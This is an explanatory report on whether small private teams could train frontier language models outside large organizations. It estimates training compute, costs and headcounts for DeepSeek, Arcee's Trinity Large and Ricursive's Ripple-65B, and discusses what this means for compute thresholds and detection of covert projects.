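# Can small private teams train frontier AI models without large organizations?

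## What does training a frontier model involve, and who does the work?

A frontier model is an AI model about as capable as the strongest of its time, so the standard rises every few months. In 2026 these are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict text and then, with further training, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs thousands of people, and a single developer can spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing.

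Some proposals for controlling AI would pause frontier training or allow it only under licence. A regulator can easily find a company that sells its models to the public, but a private group that never declares itself is harder to find. How much harder depends on the people, data, hardware and money the group needs. In this report, a small private team is a non-state group with between one and about 200 technical staff, whatever its funding. A covert effort is training that such a team hides because the law forbids it or requires the team to declare it.

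### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Training means adjusting the parameters until the predictions are good.

Training starts with collecting data. Engineers gather text from web crawls, books and code repositories, remove menus and duplicate pages, and use smaller models to score the rest for quality. Then they decide how much code and mathematics to include, and which languages. They need to be able to run programs over enormous collections of files, but they also need to read samples themselves, because a bad filter can discard useful pages for weeks before anyone notices.

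Before committing to a large run, researchers test their ideas on small models. They change one thing at a time, plot how the results improve with size, and extrapolate to the full scale. Many changes that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Knowing which will carry over is largely tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from written instructions. This stage produces a recipe, the combination of architecture, data mixture, settings and training stages that yields a given model.

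Pretraining is usually the longest stage. The model predicts each next token across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct prediction more likely. Researchers track progress through the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The difficulty is mostly engineering. The model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across thousands, which must exchange results every few seconds. Chips break, and a numerical bug can make the loss jump or flatten early without stopping the run. Keeping thousands of machines working together is a specialty that few people have practised at the largest scale.

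Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful. People write example answers or rank the ones the model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and an automatic check rewards the attempts that work. Specialists have to build those tasks and checks. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds such training environments and manages the vendors who supply them, and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks.

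Post-training can add a great deal to a model's capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation set-ups differed, so small gaps mean little, but the figures suggest that a team with a good base model still has much of the work to do. They also suggest how far a team might get by starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and train further, and doing only the later stages.

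Staff evaluate the model throughout the project. They write tests, check that the questions have not leaked into the training data, and bring in experts to judge answers that no program can grade. A covert team might skip the safety tests that a public company performs, but it would still have to measure the model's performance to know whether an experiment had worked.

### Counting the compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pretraining, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

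FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, and some of the extra arithmetic for long texts. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts.

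The word "active" matters because of a design called mixture-of-experts. In such a model, many layers consist of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, but they still take up memory and hold knowledge used for other tokens. The design is attractive because the model can store more without needing more computation to train.

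In a reply on the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who is outside Anthropic, guesses that the company's Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, one in eight of the total, and were trained on 60 tokens for each active parameter. His guess implies 27 trillion tokens and training compute of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion). Counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would give nearly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eight times too much.

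A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100s almost four months. The H100, a chip that analysts commonly use as a yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, the run takes roughly 70 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour).

### Where the frontier stands in December 2026

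The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the index's record with a score of 174.

Labs normally keep their training compute secret, but on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also clarified that the compute figures include post-training, backslashN reports.

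"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the strongest Claude models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's figure for Fable 5.0, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is a guess, but it is consistent with the wording. The safe conclusion is that 10²⁶ FLOP was enough for models close to the top in 2026 but may not have been enough for the very best.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the decline at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, thanks to better algorithms and data. Nesov similarly reasons that if the methods that arrived in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, a developer who has them could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10²⁶ FLOP.

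The frontier is also advancing, and by one measure it has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to the pretraining results OpenAI published for 13 models. It found that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before, which is about seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that scores on capability tests have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Reaching the 2026 level gets cheaper every year, but a small team that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep up with companies that get the same savings and also buy more chips.

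Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity as a number of H100 chips. The 25,000 chips in the example above would be about 1/800 of that stock. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of it.

There is a similar gap between the cost of one training run and a whole company's spending. In a 2025 note reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the difference is due to growth. Much of the rest pays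 for serving customers, running experiments and training models that are never released. The cost of a final training run (the one that produces the released model) is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the whole programme, which also includes experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

### Who does the work

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, a figure that EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes from the company's registration filing. Technical staff made up 56% of the workforce, down from 61%, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). That is roughly 3,000 people, and far from all of them train models. Technical staff at an AI company also build the apps, guard the networks and keep the service running for customers. Job titles do not help an outsider to sort them, because the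 labs have taken to calling everyone a "member of technical staff", as Dunham (2026) describes in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*

Job advertisements give a better view. In early March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson sorted the leading labs' open positions by role. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work, including helping customers install the products, made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3% of its list, so it had about 700 openings in total, around 50 of them in research.

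If Anthropic's workforce had the same make-up as its job openings, about 640 of its 5,300 employees would be researchers. This estimate is weak, because Denain and Hutcheson warn that job listings reflect the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, and that one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Sales was also growing fastest, so researchers made up a smaller share of openings than of staff. And the engineers who keep a training cluster running may not be counted as researchers. A large lab probably has hundreds of people working directly on training, perhaps more, but far fewer than its total staff.

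Comparisons between companies need the same care. Epoch AI's database of staff counts tries to count full-time, permanent employees and leaves out part-time data contractors. For Google, it counts the main AI division, Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total includes lawyers, recruiters and other support staff, whose counterparts at Google may work elsewhere in the parent company. Google's existing sales force also sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's job openings are a poor guide to sales hiring. Outsourcing makes comparison harder still. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, advertised 27 jobs in producing human data, while the other three companies had no dedicated openings for labelers and tend to outsource that work or hire for it less visibly.

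The author lists in technical reports, which many outsiders use to judge a team's size, mix very different amounts of work. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models separates core contributors, who spent at least two thirds of the project's duration on it, from other contributors, who spent at least a fifth. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with a far smaller staff than its American rivals, marks people who have since left with an asterisk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 names. Few labs say how long each person worked, so a list of 200 could represent 200 full-time jobs or 60. The lists also seldom include the contractors who write and grade training examples, the cloud provider's engineers, or the volunteers behind the open-source software that every lab uses. An author list is therefore likely to overstate the size of the core team but understate the total labor that went into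 the model.

Headcount has also become less informative as AI agents take over some of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

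### Visible organization or a few skilled people?

Many people expect that frontier training will always require an organization too large to hide. Its stages require different specialists, some of the skill comes only from experience with large training runs, and the companies with the most money and the best tools still employ thousands of people. On this view, a covert effort would have to recruit from a small pool of known experts, and others would notice their absence.

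Others think a few skilled people are enough. Much of a big lab's payroll goes to people who sell and support products, whom a secret project would not need. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had just 52 employees in 2016, though models were tiny then compared with today's. Staff were the smaller expense even before the current boom. The same source quotes a projection that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on staff. If chips are the main cost and AI agents can do more of the labor, headcount may matter less than it seems to.

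BackslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The example in the thread is Plan A, which proposes that developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A had modeled, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov was less alarmed and answered that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. According to IT之家, McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026.

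A lower threshold helps only with developers who report their training runs or whose clusters inspectors already know about. To find the others, inspectors need signatures, which are observable traces such as chip purchases, power use and hiring. When a dangerous model takes less compute, inspectors have to rely more on traces left by the staff, such as hiring, so it matters more whether the work takes 500 people or five.

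## How many people, chips and dollars stood behind DeepSeek's models?

DeepSeek is a good case for testing both views because it has published the cost of its training runs, the hardware it used and the names of its staff. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model that scored about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models. R1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, followed in January 2025, and the US stock market fell sharply. Much of the shock came from the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as V3's training cost.

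### What the $5.576 million covers

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3's full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training only 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

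2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the dollar figure is what it would have cost to rent the same chip time. Pretraining lasted about 54 days.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives its pretraining compute:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

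That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below.

The GPU-hours and the operation count are consistent with each other. They imply that each chip did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in the usual 16-bit format, which is ordinary for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the claim with general formulas, which predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is lower, at $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a lower price for chip time. It concludes that DeepSeek's design follows the known scaling laws. The GPU-hour figure is therefore credible, and the dispute is over what it leaves out.

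DeepSeek stated in its report that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to measure its effect. The report describes some of this work. Before adopting 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both the old and the new format, one with 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. If the larger one had 21 billion active parameters, like the similar, earlier DeepSeek-V2, its two runs took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7% of V3's total, to settle one design decision. In another test, a coarser method of rounding made a 16-billion-parameter model's training break down.

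The post-training figure is also incomplete. V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case one from the R1 series. The cost table leaves out both the training of that model and salaries. The report credits 199 people, and at an assumed $100,000 a year each, their salaries would total about $20 million a year, more than three times the cost of the run.

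### The extra cost of R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model, mainly through reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in *Nature*. For each mathematics or programming problem, the model wrote 16 answers. Simple programs checked them, and the training algorithm scored each one against the rest of the group:

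score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then made the better answers more likely. Because each answer was judged against the others in its group, DeepSeek did not have to train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do, as an older method requires. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained only this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

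The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), itemizes the cost. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (512 H800s for about 198 hours), R1 itself took 41,000, and creating example data took 5,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. This excludes earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Some news coverage treated the $294,000 as the whole price. R1 added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours. A group that started from V3's free base model would pay only for this second stage, but it would need people who could make the reinforcement learning work.

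### Why other estimates run into the billions

The research firm SemiAnalysis soon published far higher figures. Its *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them costs a further $944 million. It also estimates that DeepSeek has access to around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and has ordered many H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. TechSpot reports SemiAnalysis' estimate of the total as about 50,000 chips from the Hopper generation, which includes all three types. A later summary, OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, puts the cost of the servers at about $1.3 billion and spending on the chips themselves at more than $500 million.

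| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $294,000 | Chip time for R1's additional training |
| $5.576 million | Chip time for V3's final training run |
| Over $500 million | GPUs bought over the company's history (OODA Loop) |
| $944 million | Operating the servers (SemiAnalysis) |
| $1.3–1.6 billion | Buying the servers (OODA Loop and SemiAnalysis) |

The small figures are the cost of a few weeks of work on part of a fleet, and the large ones are the cost of the whole fleet. In one year, 50,000 chips can supply 438 million GPU-hours, more than 150 times what V3 used. If the servers run constantly for four years, SemiAnalysis's estimates of purchase and operating costs come to about $1.45 per GPU-hour, not far from the $2 that DeepSeek assumed. The $1.6 billion estimate is therefore no reason to reject the $5.576 million one.

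The cost of developing V3 must lie somewhere between these two numbers, probably well above $5.576 million, but the public figures don't allow a closer estimate. The first number leaves out the research. The second includes chips that did other things, because DeepSeek and High-Flyer share the hardware and use it for financial trading and serving customers as well as for training and research. SemiAnalysis's totals are also an outsider's estimates, and the two versions of the server cost differ by $300 million.

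### The cluster High-Flyer had already built

Before V3, High-Flyer had a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2 with 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. Its engineers chose the version of the chip that plugs into standard server slots, which is cheaper but has slower links to other chips. According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), the design roughly halved the construction cost. It reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system with less than 60% of the power.

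To get that performance, the engineers had to write much of the software themselves. One program combined results from many chips, another helped split the training across them, and a new file system moved data quickly without blocking other traffic. They also built a management platform to deal with network congestion and broken hardware. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so on paper the cluster was equal to around 3,000 H100s, more than the 2,048 H800s that later trained V3.

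DeepSeek had a head start over a new group with the same budget because it could draw on a working cluster and on engineers who had learned from its failures.

### The engineering that saved compute

Later hardware brought new limits, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the team matched each design decision to them. Four techniques account for much of the efficiency, and they require different skills.

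V3's mixture-of-experts design cuts the arithmetic for each token to about an eighteenth of what using all 671 billion parameters would need. It is hard to keep the experts equally busy, though. If too many tokens go to one expert, the chips that hold it fall behind and the others wait. Developers usually penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse.

DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router picks the experts with the highest sum of relevance score and bonus. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of idle ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their answers carry. To develop a method like this, a team needs researchers who understand how models learn and enough spare compute to compare alternatives at a realistic size.

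Attention lets a model use earlier parts of a text. To avoid repeating work, the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, and with long texts these fill the chip's memory. V3 uses latent attention, which compresses these numbers into one short list per token, keeps a small separate record of the token's position, and reconstructs the rest when needed. This saves memory mainly while the model is generating text, so it did little to reduce V3's $5.576 million training cost. It was more useful for serving customers and for reinforcement learning such as R1's, in which the model generated answers of up to tens of thousands of tokens. The work is mostly mathematical, and in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang traced the idea to one young researcher and said a team then needed several months to make it work.

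FP8 stores each number in 8 bits, half the usual 16. In theory, the chip can multiply these numbers twice as fast, but the format covers only a narrow range. Software has to scale values to fit, and one unusually large value can make the others in its group round to zero. DeepSeek's engineers therefore used many small groups, each with its own scale.

DeepSeek's engineers found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up FP8 products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. Their code regularly moves the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip, and the most sensitive operations stay in higher precision throughout. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit version. This work requires specialists in numerical computing who can also program the chip directly.

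**Communication code.** V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel to them and back. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, lets the chips compute on one batch of data while they send and receive another. Links within a server are about three times as fast as links between servers, so the router sends each token to at most four servers, and chips within those servers pass it on. The engineers wrote some of the communication code in Nvidia's low-level instruction language and limited communication to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. People who design neural networks don't normally have the skills for this work.

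One very able person might have two of these skills but is unlikely to have all four. DeepSeek has since published its methods in detail, so a later team could copy them instead of inventing them.

### How many people, and who they were

The V3 report credits about 150 people in research and engineering, 31 in data annotation, and 18 in business and compliance. If the annotators count as technical staff, the technical total is about 180, within the limit of 200 for a small private team. Liang is listed alphabetically among the researchers and engineers.

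*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the model DeepSeek released in April 2026, names 318 people, more than the V3 report did. Of these, 270 are in research and engineering, 80% more than about sixteen months earlier, and 48 are in business and compliance. The report has no separate heading for annotators, though three names from V3's annotation group reappear under business and compliance.

Few of the original team left. Each report marks ten researchers or engineers as departed, but at least 120 of the 150 people on the V3 list appear on the V4 list as current members, so much of the know-how from V3 was still in the company. Daya Guo, first author on the *Nature* paper, was among those who left. That paper lists new addresses for contributors who had left, including Citadel Securities in Hong Kong, three Chinese universities and a high school in Shanghai. The school and university addresses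 suggest that some were students or interns.

The company had little formal hierarchy. In the 36Kr interview, Liang said researchers chose their own problems, recruited colleagues to help and used the training cluster without asking for approval. If a project showed promise, management gave it more resources. This arrangement can save a lot of coordination, but it requires spare chips for ideas that may fail.

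DeepSeek's staff had less international experience than outsiders might have expected. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of researchers who wrote its papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution. The study covered 232 researchers across five papers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hoover Institution at Stanford Analyzes 201 Researchers*, and 201 of them had career histories clear enough to use. Of those 201, more than half had never left China to study or work. Only 24% had any US ties, and 63% of that group had spent just one year there.

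However, they were experienced researchers. Zegart and Johnston identified a "key team" of 31 top contributors who averaged more than 1,500 citations each. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that this team was more evenly strong than OpenAI's, which had a few very highly cited standouts.

In a 2026 update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Johnston and Zegart found that median citations for the whole group had risen from 249 to 681. Part of the increase reflects attention to DeepSeek's own papers in 2025, so it is weak evidence that the staff were already prominent when they built V3. Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The 80 contributors with some US affiliation were the most accomplished, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China.

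The Hoover studies show that Chinese universities had trained most of the people DeepSeek needed, so it did not have to hire famous researchers from American labs. But it had dozens of established researchers, and a group without them could not expect the same results just by matching its headcount.

### What changed with V4

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and it trained on about 33 trillion tokens:

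6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is three times V3's pretraining compute, but less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip had done as much useful work as in V3's training, the run would have taken 7.9 million H800 GPU-hours, worth about $16 million at $2 an hour.

The result for V4-Pro, which counts only pretraining, is also 3% below 10²⁵ FLOP, the reporting threshold that Anthropic recommends. Post-training may well have pushed the total over the threshold, since DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to learn from them all.

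The smaller model, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. This took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's pretraining. In DeepSeek's internal tests, V4-Flash's base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks.

V4 did not reach the frontier. DeepSeek estimated, based on reasoning tests, that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models. It was also slightly worse than the leading closed models at agent tasks.

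The company responded by growing. *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it planned to at least double every department. That month Liang also led a large funding round and kept control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). In September DeepSeek advertised another 150 engineering posts in backend development and computing systems for agents, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*. It wanted people with two to ten years' experience. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) describes the team as still expanding rapidly in late October.

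If DeepSeek doubles its research and engineering staff from the V4 level, it will have about 540. The September advertisements suggest that much of the extra work is on the systems that agents train and run on, which V3's post-training hardly needed.

### A small team or a well-equipped lab?

V3's headcount supports the case for small teams. A technical staff of 181 built a model that came close to the best of late 2024, while Anthropic now has roughly 3,000. An even smaller team might have been enough, since this one was inventing methods as well as applying them, and some of the people listed probably contributed little.

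The rest of the evidence suggests that DeepSeek was a mid-sized, well-equipped lab. It had a rich parent company, thousands of chips for experiments, software its engineers had developed on an earlier cluster, and specialists in several fields that rarely overlap. A private group that hired 180 good people and rented 2,048 chips for two months would have matched the visible part of the project, but not the preparation that made a single successful run possible. DeepSeek is therefore much stronger evidence that a frontier lab doesn't need thousands of employees than that it doesn't need an organization.

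## How small are the other labs that have trained large models?

DeepSeek came close to the frontier with about 180 technical staff, but it started with its parent company's money and a working cluster. Several labs with a few dozen employees have since trained language models from scratch. Two American startups, Arcee AI and Ricursive Intelligence, have published enough about their costs and methods to be compared with DeepSeek.

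### Arcee's Trinity Large

Arcee AI, a San Francisco startup, spent its first two years adapting other companies' open-weight models for business customers. This was all post-training, and 64 H100s were enough. In July 2025 Arcee released a small model of its own, with 4.5 billion parameters, and then decided to build one almost 90 times as large. In Interconnects' interview *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, its leaders said they did so because Meta had pulled back from open models and many of their American customers were uncomfortable with Chinese ones.

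The new model, Trinity Large, came out in preview in January 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe pretraining it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 B300s, Nvidia chips from the generation after the H100. The run lasted 33 days, according to The Decoder. The usual rule gives its compute:

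6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 took two and a half times as much, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 75 times as much.

VentureBeat describes Arcee as a team of 30 that had raised just under $50 million, and reports that it committed $20 million to the 33-day run. Arcee said in a statement quoted by Interconnects that the $20 million covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. The price of chip time supports Arcee's account. The run used about 1.6 million GPU-hours, so spending $20 million on the run alone would mean paying more than $12 per GPU-hour, six times the rate DeepSeek assumed for the H800. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $8 million.

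Some of the rest paid for smaller training runs. Arcee first trained Trinity Mini, with 26 billion parameters, to find problems before they became expensive, and trained the even smaller Trinity Nano in spare chip time. The two runs lasted about 45 and 30 days, respectively, on as many as 512 H200s. Together they may have taken 900,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the large run, though on slower chips.

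Mark McQuade, Arcee's chief executive, said the company had committed 65% to 70% of its capital to the models. $20 million is only about 40% of what Arcee had raised, so he may have meant the money it still had. Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the models every day. Customer projects needed the same researchers, so the company gave up most of its revenue work until the models were finished.

### More than half the contributors worked elsewhere

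The technical report credits 66 people, and only 29 of them are from Arcee. Another 30 are from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. The other seven are from Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters and supplied the software for reinforcement learning.

DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data. It also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, mostly by having models rewrite good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, described DatologyAI as almost an extension of Arcee's own research team. DatologyAI states that data quality and curation became the limiting factor once Arcee moved from adapting models to training them. It has a commercial reason to stress this, but Arcee outsourced all the curation, which suggests that its own staff could not have done it in six months.

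The credits don't show how long each person worked, and DatologyAI's list includes its leadership, so the full-time team was probably well below 66. That team was still larger than the 13 people at Arcee who worked on the models daily. A team without a partner like DatologyAI could download an open dataset. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview and trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thought the results would be somewhat worse, partly because open datasets still had too few tokens.

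### Ten days of collapsing runs

Arcee had never pretrained a model close to this size, and the first ten days went badly. Each attempt started well, but after about a trillion tokens the router began to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the loss stopped falling. The engineers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and made other small corrections. Each change helped for a while before the problem returned.

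With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once. One was a new way of balancing the experts, adapted from DeepSeek's, which they had tested only briefly on very small models. They also gave up 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek's numerical specialists had got to work for V3. After that, the loss fell smoothly for the rest of the run. The team never found out which change had solved the problem, because they had no time for controlled tests.

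The new B300 chips caused trouble too. Some versions of PyTorch, the main software library for training, did not fully support them, and others ran slowly on them. The engineers had to search through PyTorch's daily test versions for one that worked. The data center also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs.

Each B300 averaged about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second over the 33 days. That is a third less than DeepSeek got from the H800, although VentureBeat describes the B300 as twice as fast as the previous generation. Part of the gap comes from Trinity's design, which activates so few parameters for each token that the chips spend more time moving data. The failed starts may account for some of it, if the 33 days include them. The rest is probably due to a shortage of people like those who wrote DeepSeek's communication and 8-bit code.

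### Ricursive's Ripple-65B

Ricursive Intelligence, in Palo Alto, builds AI for designing computer chips. In November 2026 it released Ripple-65B Preview, an open-weight version of the model it uses for that work. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* puts the full cost of research and development at $32 million, including small-scale experiments, work on the data mixture, synthetic data, evaluation, debugging and the final run. Ricursive does not mention salaries, but the figure is still much closer to the cost of a whole programme than DeepSeek's $5.576 million.

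Ripple is a dense model, which means that all 65 billion parameters are active for every token. It trained on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × 65 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Ripple therefore took three and a half times as much pretraining compute as Trinity Large, which has six times as many parameters. Ricursive accepted the extra compute to keep its infrastructure simple. A dense model has no router that can become unstable, and it doesn't need to send tokens to experts on other chips. The engineers used a simple method to split the model across chips, wrote no custom low-level code and did without 8-bit formats. The chips still did useful work at 40% of their rated speed, compared with roughly 10% for Trinity's. A small team with money may find it cheaper to buy more chip time than to hire specialists who could reduce the amount it needs.

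The announcement does not give the number or type of chips. If they were H100s, pretraining took about 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $6.5 million at $2 an hour, or a fifth of the $32 million. Much of the rest went to finding a training recipe that worked. Ricursive's researchers started from a published recipe and tested changes on a series of small models. They dropped one change because it helped the smallest models but not a model with 4 billion parameters. Another change began to help only at 4 billion parameters.

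Ricursive's headcount is less certain. Yespress' *Ricursive Intelligence*, a company profile from early 2026, gives about 19 people. The jobs site startups.gallery lists 11 to 50 and shows that in January the company was hiring a researcher in language-model scaling and an engineer in language-model infrastructure. By November the staff was probably larger, perhaps a few dozen. Some employees design chips or chip-design software, so fewer would have worked on Ripple.

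| | DeepSeek-V3 | Trinity Large | Ripple-65B Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 180 technical | 30, plus two partner companies | About 19 in early 2026 |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 2,048 B300s | Number not given |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 17 trillion | 12 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Money | $5.576 million | $20 million | $32 million |
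| What the money covers | Chip time for the final run | Compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models | Research and development, including the final run |

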